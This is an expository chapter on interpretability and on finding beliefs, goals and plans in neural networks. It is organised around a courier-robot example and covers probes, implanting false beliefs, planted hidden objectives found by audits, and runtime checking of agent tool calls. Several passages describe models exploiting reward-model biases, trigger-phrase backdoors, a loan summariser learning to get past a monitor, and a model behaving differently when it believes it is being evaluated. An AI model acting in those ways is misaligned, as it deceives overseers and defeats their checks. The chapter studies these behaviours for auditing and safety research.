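A conversation also offers less evidence than a courier's movements through a hospital. If the courier reports that it is going to ward 3 but drives to the laundry, its actions contradict its report. When a chatbot makes two conflicting statements, the only evidence is text, and it isn't obvious which statement reflects its belief.

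Their argument is strongest for short conversations in which nobody has given the model a task. In the "banana" trial, the prompt supplied a goal, and the model's later hints were easy to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest that studying models that write code or use software tools may also help, because these models act as well as talk. But the difficulty can easily return, as it did in the explosive translation, where changing one sentence changed the model's behaviour and the experimenters couldn't tell whether a belief or a goal was responsible.

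Smith and colleagues accept that extra evidence won't always lead to a unique answer. Someone who has left a keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or somewhere in the flat, and there may be no fact about exactly which of these they believe. Such vagueness is usually harmless, but the difference between ward 3 and a green door matters because the medicine would end up in different places.

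Anyone trying to identify the motive behind an incident faces the same problem. Suppose that during a test the robot courier breaks into an office that holds both the list of correct deliveries and the program that scores them. It might have wanted to copy the list, or to find out how the scoring works. A log of which files it opened, and in what order, is evidence for one motive over the other only if the courier could tell the files apart and was searching efficiently. If a language model controls the courier, the model's written reasoning is further evidence, though it doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

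Ward and colleagues' test suggests a better experiment. In a simulation, investigators can give the robot the list in advance and see whether it still breaks in. If it does, getting the list wasn't a sufficient reason by itself. They can then explain the scoring to it and try again. Each rerun must keep everything else that matters to the robot the same, such as whether it suspects a test. If several robots took part, the investigators need to run the experiment on more than one of them, since one may have wanted the list while another was following the first one's instructions.

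## Finding beliefs, goals and plans inside a trained network

If engineers can't tell from watching the courier robot whether it is trying to reach ward 3 or a green door, they can examine its network. They can record every activation while the robot drives, then replay the same moment with some of them changed to see what effect this has.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the courier's network registers that the patients are asleep. She records the activations of one layer, a list of numbers h, in a few thousand situations, and labels each situation "asleep" or "awake" from the ward's records. She then fits a second list of numbers, v, and a constant b, so that

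P(asleep) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = v·h + b,

comes out near 1 when the patients are asleep and near 0 when they are awake. The product v·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The robot's own parameters stay fixed throughout, and the engineer scores the probe on situations that she kept out of the fitting.

A probe's high score shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may never use it. In the earlier example, a probe could perfectly read the disconnected monitor activation even though that activation has no effect on the robot's driving.

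Causal intervention is a stronger test. The engineer changes the activations so that the probe gives the opposite reading, leaves the rest of the network alone, and watches what the robot does. For this kind of probe, the smallest change that turns s into −s is

h′ = h − 2s v / |v|²,

where |v|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. With only two activations, let v = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (1, 1). Then s = 2, and the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the patients are asleep. The edited activations are (0.52, 0.36), for which s = −2 and the probability is 0.12. If the network uses this information, a courier on a routine delivery should now take the lift, as it would if the patients were awake.

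In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains why this second step mattered. He distinguishes information, which is what a state correlates with, from use, which is what the state brings about, and notes that theories of mental content increasingly appeal to both.

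Interventions can mislead too. The direction v may also encode something that always accompanied sleep in the recordings, such as dim lighting. A large edit can put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Researchers therefore often compare an edit with a random change of the same size.

### Four requirements for a belief

Even a representation that the network uses may not be a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for counting a representation in a large language model as a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The table compares them with KD45, the usual logic of belief.

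| Requirement | What it demands | Nearest principle in KD45 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the readings are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer | none, since KD45 drops axiom T and allows false beliefs |
| Coherence | the readings fit together across "not", "and" and changes of wording | K and D |
| Uniformity | one way of reading works across different subjects | none |
| Use | the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to choose its output | none |

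Three of the four requirements help to identify a model's beliefs, whereas KD45 constrains beliefs that have already been identified. None of the requirements corresponds to axioms 4 and 5 of KD45, which concern an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, so a model could meet all four requirements without representing anything about what it believes.

Even a model whose probabilities are perfectly coherent can violate KD45. Herrmann and Levinstein allow the readings to be probabilities, and ask that they roughly obey the probability axioms. If a model gives two independent sentences a probability of 0.9 each, it should give their conjunction 0.81. If an engineer counts anything above 0.85 as a belief, the model believes each sentence but not their conjunction, which is impossible for a normal modal operator such as KD45's. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a long enough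 conjunction of uncertain, independent sentences can fall below any threshold short of 1.

Earlier attempts to find beliefs show why no single requirement is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein later found that the probes failed on negated sentences. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, which is the same problem as with the green door. Adding negations removes only one of the possible confusions. A probe could still be tracking "true and easy to check online", which matches "true" on almost any list of settled facts.

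Coherence has the same weakness. Collin Burns and colleagues looked, without using labels, for a direction that gives a sentence and its negation opposite readings, but "true in some particular imaginary world" also meets that condition. On uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when they phrased the statements negatively. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity and add that better methods of reading might restore uniformity.

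To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. An experimenter shifts the model's activations towards representing "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. But this prediction depends on the model trying to give good advice. A model that aims to deceive also benefits from true beliefs, but uses them to give different answers. The test therefore requires an assumption about the model's goal, just as inferring a goal from behaviour requires an assumption about beliefs.

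### Implanting false beliefs

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the belief themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a language model believe 24 false facts, one at a time, and measured how deeply each took hold. One of the facts was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They compared three methods:

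- telling the model the fact in its prompt
- editing the parameters that seem to store the true fact
- synthetic document fine-tuning, which here meant further training on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the false fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages

The researchers then tested whether the model applied the fact in indirectly related tasks, whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represented the fact as true. For the fact about cakes, related tasks included writing software for an oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

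Editing the parameters did poorly throughout. Prompting worked well on the related tasks, but models often dropped the fact under pressure. Fine-tuning usually did well both on the related tasks and under pressure. The fine-tuned models mostly kept the belief when told that someone had just trained them on something false, and when another model debated them and pointed out contradictions. Asking a fine-tuned reasoning model to think for longer made almost no difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

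An ordinary truth probe mostly classed the false fact as true and the real fact as false, both for fine-tuned models and for models that had only read the false fact in a prompt. But the prompted models gave up the false fact easily, so such a probe may show what a model is going along with in the current conversation, which is less than most people mean by belief.

A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false facts and 20 true facts implanted together. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell the false ones from true statements, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false facts, missing only some plausible ones about recent events, including all those dated after the model's original training data ended. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the facts they caught, because invented articles contain more words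 of surprise than ordinary text does, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

A model trained to believe one of the least plausible claims, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. To preserve axiom D, one could say that the model has two sets of beliefs, each consistent, and that the question determines which set it uses, or that it has no settled belief about gravity. KD45 has only one accessibility relation for each agent, so describing the first option would require a second relation and a rule for switching between them.

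In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for a method that avoids the new training run fine-tuning needs for each set of facts. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked field before each document. They then put a new fact in the field and asked the model questions. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

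The model still sometimes wrote "the provided facts state that…", so Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using the fact without citing the field. The scores improved, but they warn that the scores also became harder to trust. A model could learn to hide the source of a claim without believing the claim any more firmly.

Implanting beliefs could also help test the courier robot's goal. If an engineer only tells the robot that painters have changed the door of ward 3, the test is ambiguous, because the robot may not believe her. Implanting the belief, and checking separately that the robot holds it, would remove much of that ambiguity. But the training might also change the robot's goals, so she would need to check that its other deliveries stayed the same.

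### Plans that nobody programmed

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes until each stands on a target. Players can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on this game by reinforcement learning alone. They gave it no search procedure and no model of the game, but its internal state carried over from one move to the next. It solved more levels when they gave it extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

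In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plans by training linear probes to predict two things for every square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activations were much more accurate than probes trained on the picture of the board. Together, the predictions form a map of the route the network is going to take. The map became more accurate as the network had more time to compute, and parts of it grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

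They then edited the maps. In levels with a short route and a longer one, they added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route and the patterns for the correct directions to squares on the long one. The network usually took the long route. The representation therefore helps control the network's moves, in addition to predicting them.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Particular groups of activations represent particular directions of movement, and certain sets of parameters extend a path from one square to the next. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activations tends to survive. The network handles each box separately, whereas a textbook search program would examine whole arrangements of the board.

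The network stores a course of action and acts on it over several moves, which is close to what Bratman argues a limited agent needs. It is less clear whether the stored plan also resists reconsideration, since the network keeps revising its map as it plays. The experiments also don't settle what the network's goal is. They show where it plans to push a particular box on a particular level, but any general goal, such as putting boxes on targets, is spread through the parameters that build the maps. If every target in training had been red, the same maps would fit a network whose goal is to push boxes onto targets and one whose goal is to push them onto red squares.

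Language models plan too, at least over short distances. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit", the last word of the second line, before it had begun writing that line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also injected unrelated words as the planned ending in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word about 70 per cent of the time. It wrote the earlier part of the line to lead up to the new word, so the injection had changed something like a plan. But the plan covers only one line, and the wider aim of writing a rhyme comes from the user's request.

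### Words a model is ready to say

Each probe so far looks for something the researcher has already thought of. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a method that produces a list of words instead. Their Jacobian lens asks how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter what the model says, now or later in the text. For a layer ℓ they calculate

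J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activations at that layer and h_final is the activations at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied texts, so J picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say and leaves out the peculiarities of one text. Multiplying the current activations by J, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives every word in its vocabulary a score.

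The highest-scoring words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the list showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. The lens directions for these words also affect the model's answers. When the model was asked to think of a sport and name it, swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed its answer from "Soccer" to "Rugby".

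A further experiment distinguishes the information a model represents from the information it uses. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's whole representation of a concept into a part built from a few lens directions, which accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent. Most of the representation therefore had little effect on what the model reported.

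Suppressing the strongest lens directions left the model fluent and able to answer multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy fell on questions that require two reasoning steps without writing them out, almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. So these representations help the model reason as well as produce text.

However, the lens can miss things that the model uses. In one test, the model had to continue a story set in the past. It chose suitable verbs, but "past" appeared in the lens's list only when the model was asked when the events took place. Similarly, if a courier controlled by a language model avoided the night ward out of habit, the words "night ward" might never appear in the list. The basic lens also covers only concepts that the model can write as a single token.

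The list also doesn't show the model's attitude to the words on it. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, "orange" was at the top of the list. When it was told to ignore a concept, it still activated that concept more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. "Orange" might therefore be on the list because the model is trying to think about it or because it is trying not to.

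Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to check their implanted beliefs by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model answered. These words appeared strongly when the original model read a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared about as weakly as they did for true facts. This agrees with the behavioural results but is not fully independent of them, because the lens measures what the model is disposed to say, and the model was trained on text in which the fact is never described as false.

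Gurnee and colleagues show that training of this kind can change a model's activity along the lens directions. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Suppressing these representations largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that what a model is ready to say about its principles can influence how it acts.

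### A target and a goal

Goals are harder to find than beliefs or plans. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) produced the clearest early result by studying a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven groups of activations in the network, called channels, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often draw the mouse towards a place without cheese by editing these channels, sometimes by changing a single number.

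They describe this as a retargetable goal representation. But the same result would follow if the channels held the network's belief about where the cheese is. Changing the address that the courier has stored for ward 3 would send it somewhere else, though it would still be trying to reach ward 3. The edit sets a target in the current maze, but the network's general goal depends on what activates the channels and on what makes the mouse approach the place they indicate. An experimenter would have to put other yellow objects, or cheese of another colour, in the maze and see which ones the channels track.

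The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals, including the cheese and the corner, depending on the context. A single operator Goal with axiom D can represent this only if its arrows change from one maze to the next, so the network's goal may be undefined until someone specifies the maze.

### Objectives planted for auditors to find

Language models can have objectives that apply across many situations. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have one, to test whether outsiders could find it. A reward model, which is a network that scores another model's answers during training, may have biases. The researchers trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, for example that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others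 on the list that it had never practised, which suggests that it had learned something like "do what reward models score highly" rather than just a set of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training documents, questioned the model in unusual ways, and looked for interpretable directions among its activations. Their success doesn't show that reading activations alone would have been enough, because the training data contained documents describing the biases. An objective that arose by accident might not be described in the training data.

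Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an investigating agent identified the same kind of planted objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and that pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of models with hidden behaviours. They found that tools that produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help an agent that had access to them, which suggests that finding evidence and recognising what it means are separate problems.

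Using the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues also found the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. Such words can help an auditor decide where to look. But "reward" could be part of a wish to earn a high score, a belief that something is scoring the answer, or an attempt to ignore the score.

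In other tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was being evaluated. Suppressing them sometimes made the model behave harmfully in ways it otherwise had not. As in the earlier test of intention, the experimenter has to rule out that the edit changed something other than the model's beliefs, such as its caution.

The planted objective is the best candidate here for a goal with a fixed content, because the behaviour spread to cases outside its training. Many other planted behaviours are weaker candidates. Smith and colleagues discuss models trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, and ask whether these deceive strategically or only carry out a conditioned reflex. They raise the same doubt about a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring some nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality.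 The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing critically about those applicants. One could test this by putting the model in a setting where critical language no longer influences the decision but some other wording does. A model that plans should switch to the wording that works there, rather than keep writing critically out of habit.

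### A log of a network's attitudes

Chalmers proposes a research programme that would bring this work together, which he calls propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is an attitude such as belief, desire or intention towards a proposition, meaning something that can be true or false. The programme aims to explain a network's behaviour by finding its attitudes. Chalmers's main challenge is "thought logging", which means building a system that lists another system's most important attitudes as they change. For the courier at two o'clock, part of a log might read:

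- Goal: the medicine is in ward 3.
- Judgement (probability 0.9): if I take the lift, the medicine will be in ward 3.
- Goal: I take the lift.

These lines have almost the same form as Goal d or Bel(lift → F d), so a thought logger would supply the attitudes that a modeller must otherwise specify when using logics of belief, desire and intention. A complete log would be infinite, because anyone who believes φ arguably also believes "φ or ψ" for every ψ. Chalmers therefore suggests listing only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones. Like a belief base, such a log is not closed under logical consequence, since it omits most of the consequences of its entries.

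He argues that finding concepts is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues took a step towards finding whole propositions. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which country the network had linked to which name. Together, the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

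Finding a network's attitude toward a proposition is harder than finding the proposition itself. Chalmers notes that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals without independent information about what the goals are. An engineer can label recordings of the hospital according to whether the patients were asleep. To train a probe for goals, she would have to label recordings of the network with the goal it had at the time, which is what she is trying to find out. She can do this when someone has given the network its goal, as in an instruction or a formula. But a probe trained on such cases detects which instruction the network has received, and may miss a goal that came only from training.

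According to externalism, a popular view in philosophy, what a system's state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. Suppose that two hospitals use courier robots with identical parameters and histories of activations. When each robot heads for "ward 3", one wants to reach a ward in Leeds and the other a ward in Lyon. If externalism is right, parameters and history alone can't determine what either robot wants, so the condition C in the linking problem also has to mention the hospital. Chalmers replies that an interpreter can include facts about the surroundings, or use a description that fits both robots' goals, such as "the ward at the end of the long corridor".

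### Whether there is anything sentence-like to find

Some philosophers would reject the programme because they think beliefs and desires need a mind, and networks have none. Chalmers proposes looking for generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees. This avoids the dispute about minds, but it sets such a low standard for having a goal that an engineer learns little from finding one. She needs to know which goal the network has and how it would pursue that goal in a new situation.

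A more specific objection comes from an argument that William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made around 1990. They considered a small network trained to judge whether 16 sentences are true, and a second trained on the same sentences plus one more. In each network, nearly every parameter helps to store every sentence. They argued that it then makes no sense to ask which stored belief caused a particular answer. But we ordinarily explain actions by identifying the belief or desire that caused them. We say that someone went to the kitchen because she wanted a drink, even if she also wanted to check the oven and would have gone for either reason. They concluded that if brains work like these networks, people have no beliefs as ordinarily understood.

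Chalmers holds that a system can have attitudes without being built out of them, so it can have beliefs even if it contains no sentence-like item for each one. Experiments on the Othello network give this view some support. Nobody can identify the parameters that store "this square holds a black piece", but when researchers changed that one fact in the network's activations, its moves changed to match. At least in the activations, then, some facts are represented separately enough to have separate effects on what the network does.

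Other results favour the sceptics. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The edited model advised travellers to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called…" with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would give both answers. The edit seems to have changed one set of connections between words, and attributing a belief to the model predicts its answers to prompts about the tower but not to prompts about Rome.

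Whether a network has beliefs may therefore depend on the subject matter as well as the network. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets their requirements. They think it would then not be very useful to say that the models have beliefs. Similarly, a courier that finds its way by thousands of separate reactions could have no representation that it would be useful to call a goal.

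## Keeping the stated goal outside the learned parameters

Engineers can store the courier robot's goal, "the medicine is in ward 3", in an ordinary program, together with the rule about the lift, and use trained networks for narrower jobs. One network detects whether the patients are asleep, another predicts how long the lift will take, and a third generates candidate plans. The program checks each plan against the goal and the rule, and only the program sends commands to the motors. On this view, engineers don't have to search a network for the robot's goal or solve the linking problem for goals, because the goal is whatever the program stores.

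### Which parts researchers let networks learn

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) sorts 98 papers by the part of the agent that machine learning handles. A paper can count under several parts.

| Part | Its job in the courier | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief representation | store what the robot takes to be true | 46 |
| Belief revision | settle a conflict between the monitor and a nurse's message | 7 |
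| Option generation | list the goals the robot could take up now | 0 |
| Intention filtering | choose which of them to commit to | 3 |
| Planning | work out the steps | 62 |

Half of the papers use a language model in some way. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers neglect some parts because those parts need verifiable outputs, which networks rarely provide.

A count of zero for option generation doesn't mean that a hand-written module generates the options. In many of these agents, a language model receives a task and writes a plan, and any choice between goals happens somewhere within that step. So the counts, in which networks mostly plan and rarely choose goals, support the explicit approach less than they seem to.

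The survey lists 17 systems with learned intentions. Ten hold them as vectors (lists of numbers inside a network), five in ordinary language and two as probabilities. Agiollo and Omicini conclude that learned intentions remain mostly implicit, so nobody can validate them. The count of ten is itself uncertain, because the survey includes agents whose designers never mention intentions. Saying that such an agent holds intentions as vectors is an interpretation that the survey doesn't test.

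A few systems divide the work as the engineers in the example would. In 2021 Montagna and colleagues let a trained decision tree add suggestions to the beliefs of an agent written in Jason. The agent decides whether to follow a suggestion or rely on knowledge that experts wrote down. In 2025 two groups, led by Frering and by Gatti, used language models to turn a person's words into goals and to explain the agent's actions, while a symbolic procedure picked the plan.

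### The charge of eliminativism

Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Hourglass*, accuse many developers of language-model agents of "eliminativism", the attitude that higher-level concepts become unnecessary once people understand the lower-level ones. They point out that chemists still use the laws of bonding even though physics explains chemical bonds. People who build and use agents think about goals, plans and beliefs, whereas a language model needs prompts and examples. This gap makes it harder to build a system from simpler parts and to understand the result.

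Their solution is a layer of shared concepts between people and whatever technology runs the agent. They model it on the Internet Protocol, which lets any application run over any kind of network. A person would send wishes and constraints through the layer and receive plans, facts and explanations in return.

Developers can reply that they already get agent-like abilities without this layer, and that explicit modules would limit performance. A hand-written library of plans covers only what its author foresaw, and a formal list of beliefs can't hold most of what a language model picks up from a page of text. This is a serious objection to hand-written planning, and probably explains why planning is the part researchers most often replace. It is a weaker objection to an explicit goal or prohibition, which can be short even when the plans are complicated.

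The comparison with chemistry also assumes that goal formulas can be true of language models, which is disputed. The laws of bonding are demonstrably true of molecules, but nobody has shown in general when a goal formula is true of a language model. The layer doesn't need an account of this to pass constraints down, because a program can enforce them, but it does need one to pass explanations up. If the robot reports that it took the lift because the delivery was urgent, the report is useful only if the urgency affected its choice.

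### A language model that writes down its intentions

In software, "ontology" can also mean a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms relate. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, wrote one with 22 classes and 71 relations, such as "motivates", which can link a belief to a desire. They put it in the prompt of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and compared the model's answers with and without it.

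In nine tests, the model had to find contradictions in everyday to-do items. With the ontology, it found contradictions in two tests that it had otherwise missed, and it reached the same conclusions in the other seven. In one test, both versions identified the contradiction in checking into a hotel while at home, but only the version with the ontology also flagged buying water filters while at work. That extra contradiction is doubtful, since people can order water filters from their desks.

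In four more tests the model wrote structured records. After a banking app showed that a friend had requested $250, the model recorded a belief about the request, a desire to pay and an intention to pay, and linked each to the next. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the work a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it doesn't fully separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's design.

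A more basic limitation is that the record is just more text that the model writes, and nothing in these tests makes the model act on the intention it has recorded. The ontology also has no axiom against conflicting intentions, because its designers wanted agents to be able to hold incompatible ones before committing. A courier could therefore record both "ride the lift now" and "leave the lift still until morning", a pair that axiom D forbids in Rao and Georgeff's logic.

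The same team also connected the ontology to SEMAS, a platform that runs hand-written rules. SEMAS turns records into beliefs, which trigger rules, and the results go back into the records. In one case study, its agents used about 100,000 statements about Italian researchers to identify advantageous affiliations. Here the records control what happens, as in AgentSpeak. If a language model wrote the records and SEMAS acted on them, the goals would be explicit and the model's mistakes would enter as false beliefs. However, the experiments test these two steps separately.

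### Checking each action before it happens

A more modest arrangement lets the language model choose the actions and keeps only the prohibitions outside it. The agent acts through tool calls, which are short commands like "ride_lift" that the model writes and ordinary software carries out. A program can inspect each call before the software carries it out.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system of this kind called Agent-C. One of its rule types requires one call to come before another. For the courier, such a rule could be

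∀t [ride_lift at t ∧ patients asleep at t → ∃t′ < t (ask_doctor at t′ ∧ the answer is "urgent")]

which means that whenever the robot rides the lift while the patients are asleep, it must earlier have asked a doctor and learned that the delivery is urgent. (A full version would also check that the answer concerned the same order.) Agent-C enforces its rules as follows:

1. The language model starts to write a tool call.
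2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to its record of earlier calls and looks up any current facts that the rules mention.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether the record could still be continued without breaking a rule.
4. If it couldn't, Agent-C rejects the call and makes the model write another. After a fixed number of failures it issues an error call that does nothing.

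Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complied with the rules before a call, it still complies afterwards. Compliance only requires that some acceptable continuation exist, so the proof guarantees little about future duties. For example, a courier that keeps postponing a required delivery remains compliant as long as it doesn't try to finish its run.

They tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Conformance measures how far the agent followed the company's policy, and utility is the share of tasks it completed while following the policy. The comparison included DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call, and the system from *AgentSpec* (2025), whose hand-written rules can't refer to facts such as who owns an order.

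| Protection | Average conformance, open-weight models | Utility, the model Qwen3-32B on shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| *AgentSpec* | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Without Agent-C, two leading models of 2025 also broke the policy fairly often. Conformance was 77.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7 per cent for GPT-5, and Agent-C raised both to 100 per cent.

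The perfect scores follow from the proof, so the utility figures are more informative. They are evidence against the claim that explicit components always limit performance, although the definition of utility favours such components, because a task completed in breach of the policy scores nothing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose by 22.6 points but utility by only 3.4, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. Apparently, blocking a violation didn't often lead the model to complete the task properly.

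The proof also covers only the formula, which can differ from the policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The published formula requires that the payment method match the original or that its name contain "gift_card". By itself, this formula would accept somebody else's gift card. The proof doesn't rule that out, though another part of the shop's software may prevent it.

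These checks take little time. *AgentSpec* reports an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions for agents that write code, whose runs last 25.4 seconds on average. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces written instructions such as "never overwrite", reports 4.38 seconds per run. The check itself takes 0.27 seconds, and 92.5 per cent of the total goes on one call to a language model, which translates the instructions for the solver. The meaning of each rule therefore depends on a learned component. If the model mistranslates an instruction, the solver will enforce the wrong rule even if the solver itself works correctly.

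A rule about the past also needs a trustworthy record of the past. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing monitor to recorded runs from three collections of agent tests. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times. With such a record, the rule "ride the lift only if a doctor has approved the delivery in the last ten minutes" becomes "flag every ride in the lift". The paper proposes a standard record with twelve fields to fill the gap.

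### A goal made entirely of mathematics

The rules so far use words such as "asleep" and "urgent", which somebody or something has to connect to what happens in the hospital. Orthogonal, an AI alignment research organisation, wants to remove such words from the goal. It rejects goals that point to concepts inside a trained model, because those concepts can break or change as the model learns. De Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis.

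Its plan has two parts. The first is a purely mathematical goal that would lead an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power to take desirable actions. Its best candidate for this goal is QACI, which, roughly, tries to define the goal through the answers a person would give to hypothetical questions. The second part is an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it.

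Networks that take LTL formulas as input already do something similar on a small scale, but the formulas' basic sentences stand for things like medicine and wards, which nobody has defined in pure mathematics. If QACI worked, it would remove the need to define each one separately.

The second part seems at least as hard. A goal that makes an ideal reasoner behave well may not do the same for a limited machine, which may pursue it badly. And if engineers train the machine on examples of goals and successful actions, goal misgeneralisation can occur again. Orthogonal therefore says that the system must be designed from the start to have a goal that people choose, but its statement of the plan contains no such design. Orthogonal expects the plan to fail in most possible futures and defends it as the best chance available.

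### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, don't require a goal without ordinary concepts. They ask for three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

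The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. The world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should allow for more outcomes than can really occur, as a precaution.

They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in dangerous systems. Testers may miss a serious fault, and someone could plant a fault that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may become less safe if other drivers start to behave differently around it. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

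For the courier, suppose that in the world model the monitor mistakes sleeping patients for waking ones on at most 1 per cent of routine deliveries, and that the robot makes 20 such deliveries a night. The verifier can add these risks to show that the chance of wrongly waking a patient is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 per night. To lower this limit to 1 per cent, the hospital would need a monitor that errs on at most one delivery in 2,000.

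The limit depends entirely on the figure for the monitor. If the engineer doesn't trust that figure, she can use a model in which the monitor may be wrong at any time, but then the verifier can't approve any routine trip in the lift. Bridge builders have well-tested theories of loads and materials, but there is no comparable theory of a hospital full of people. The lack of one seems to be the main obstacle to the proposal, although it is less serious in places built to be predictable, such as a lift shaft.

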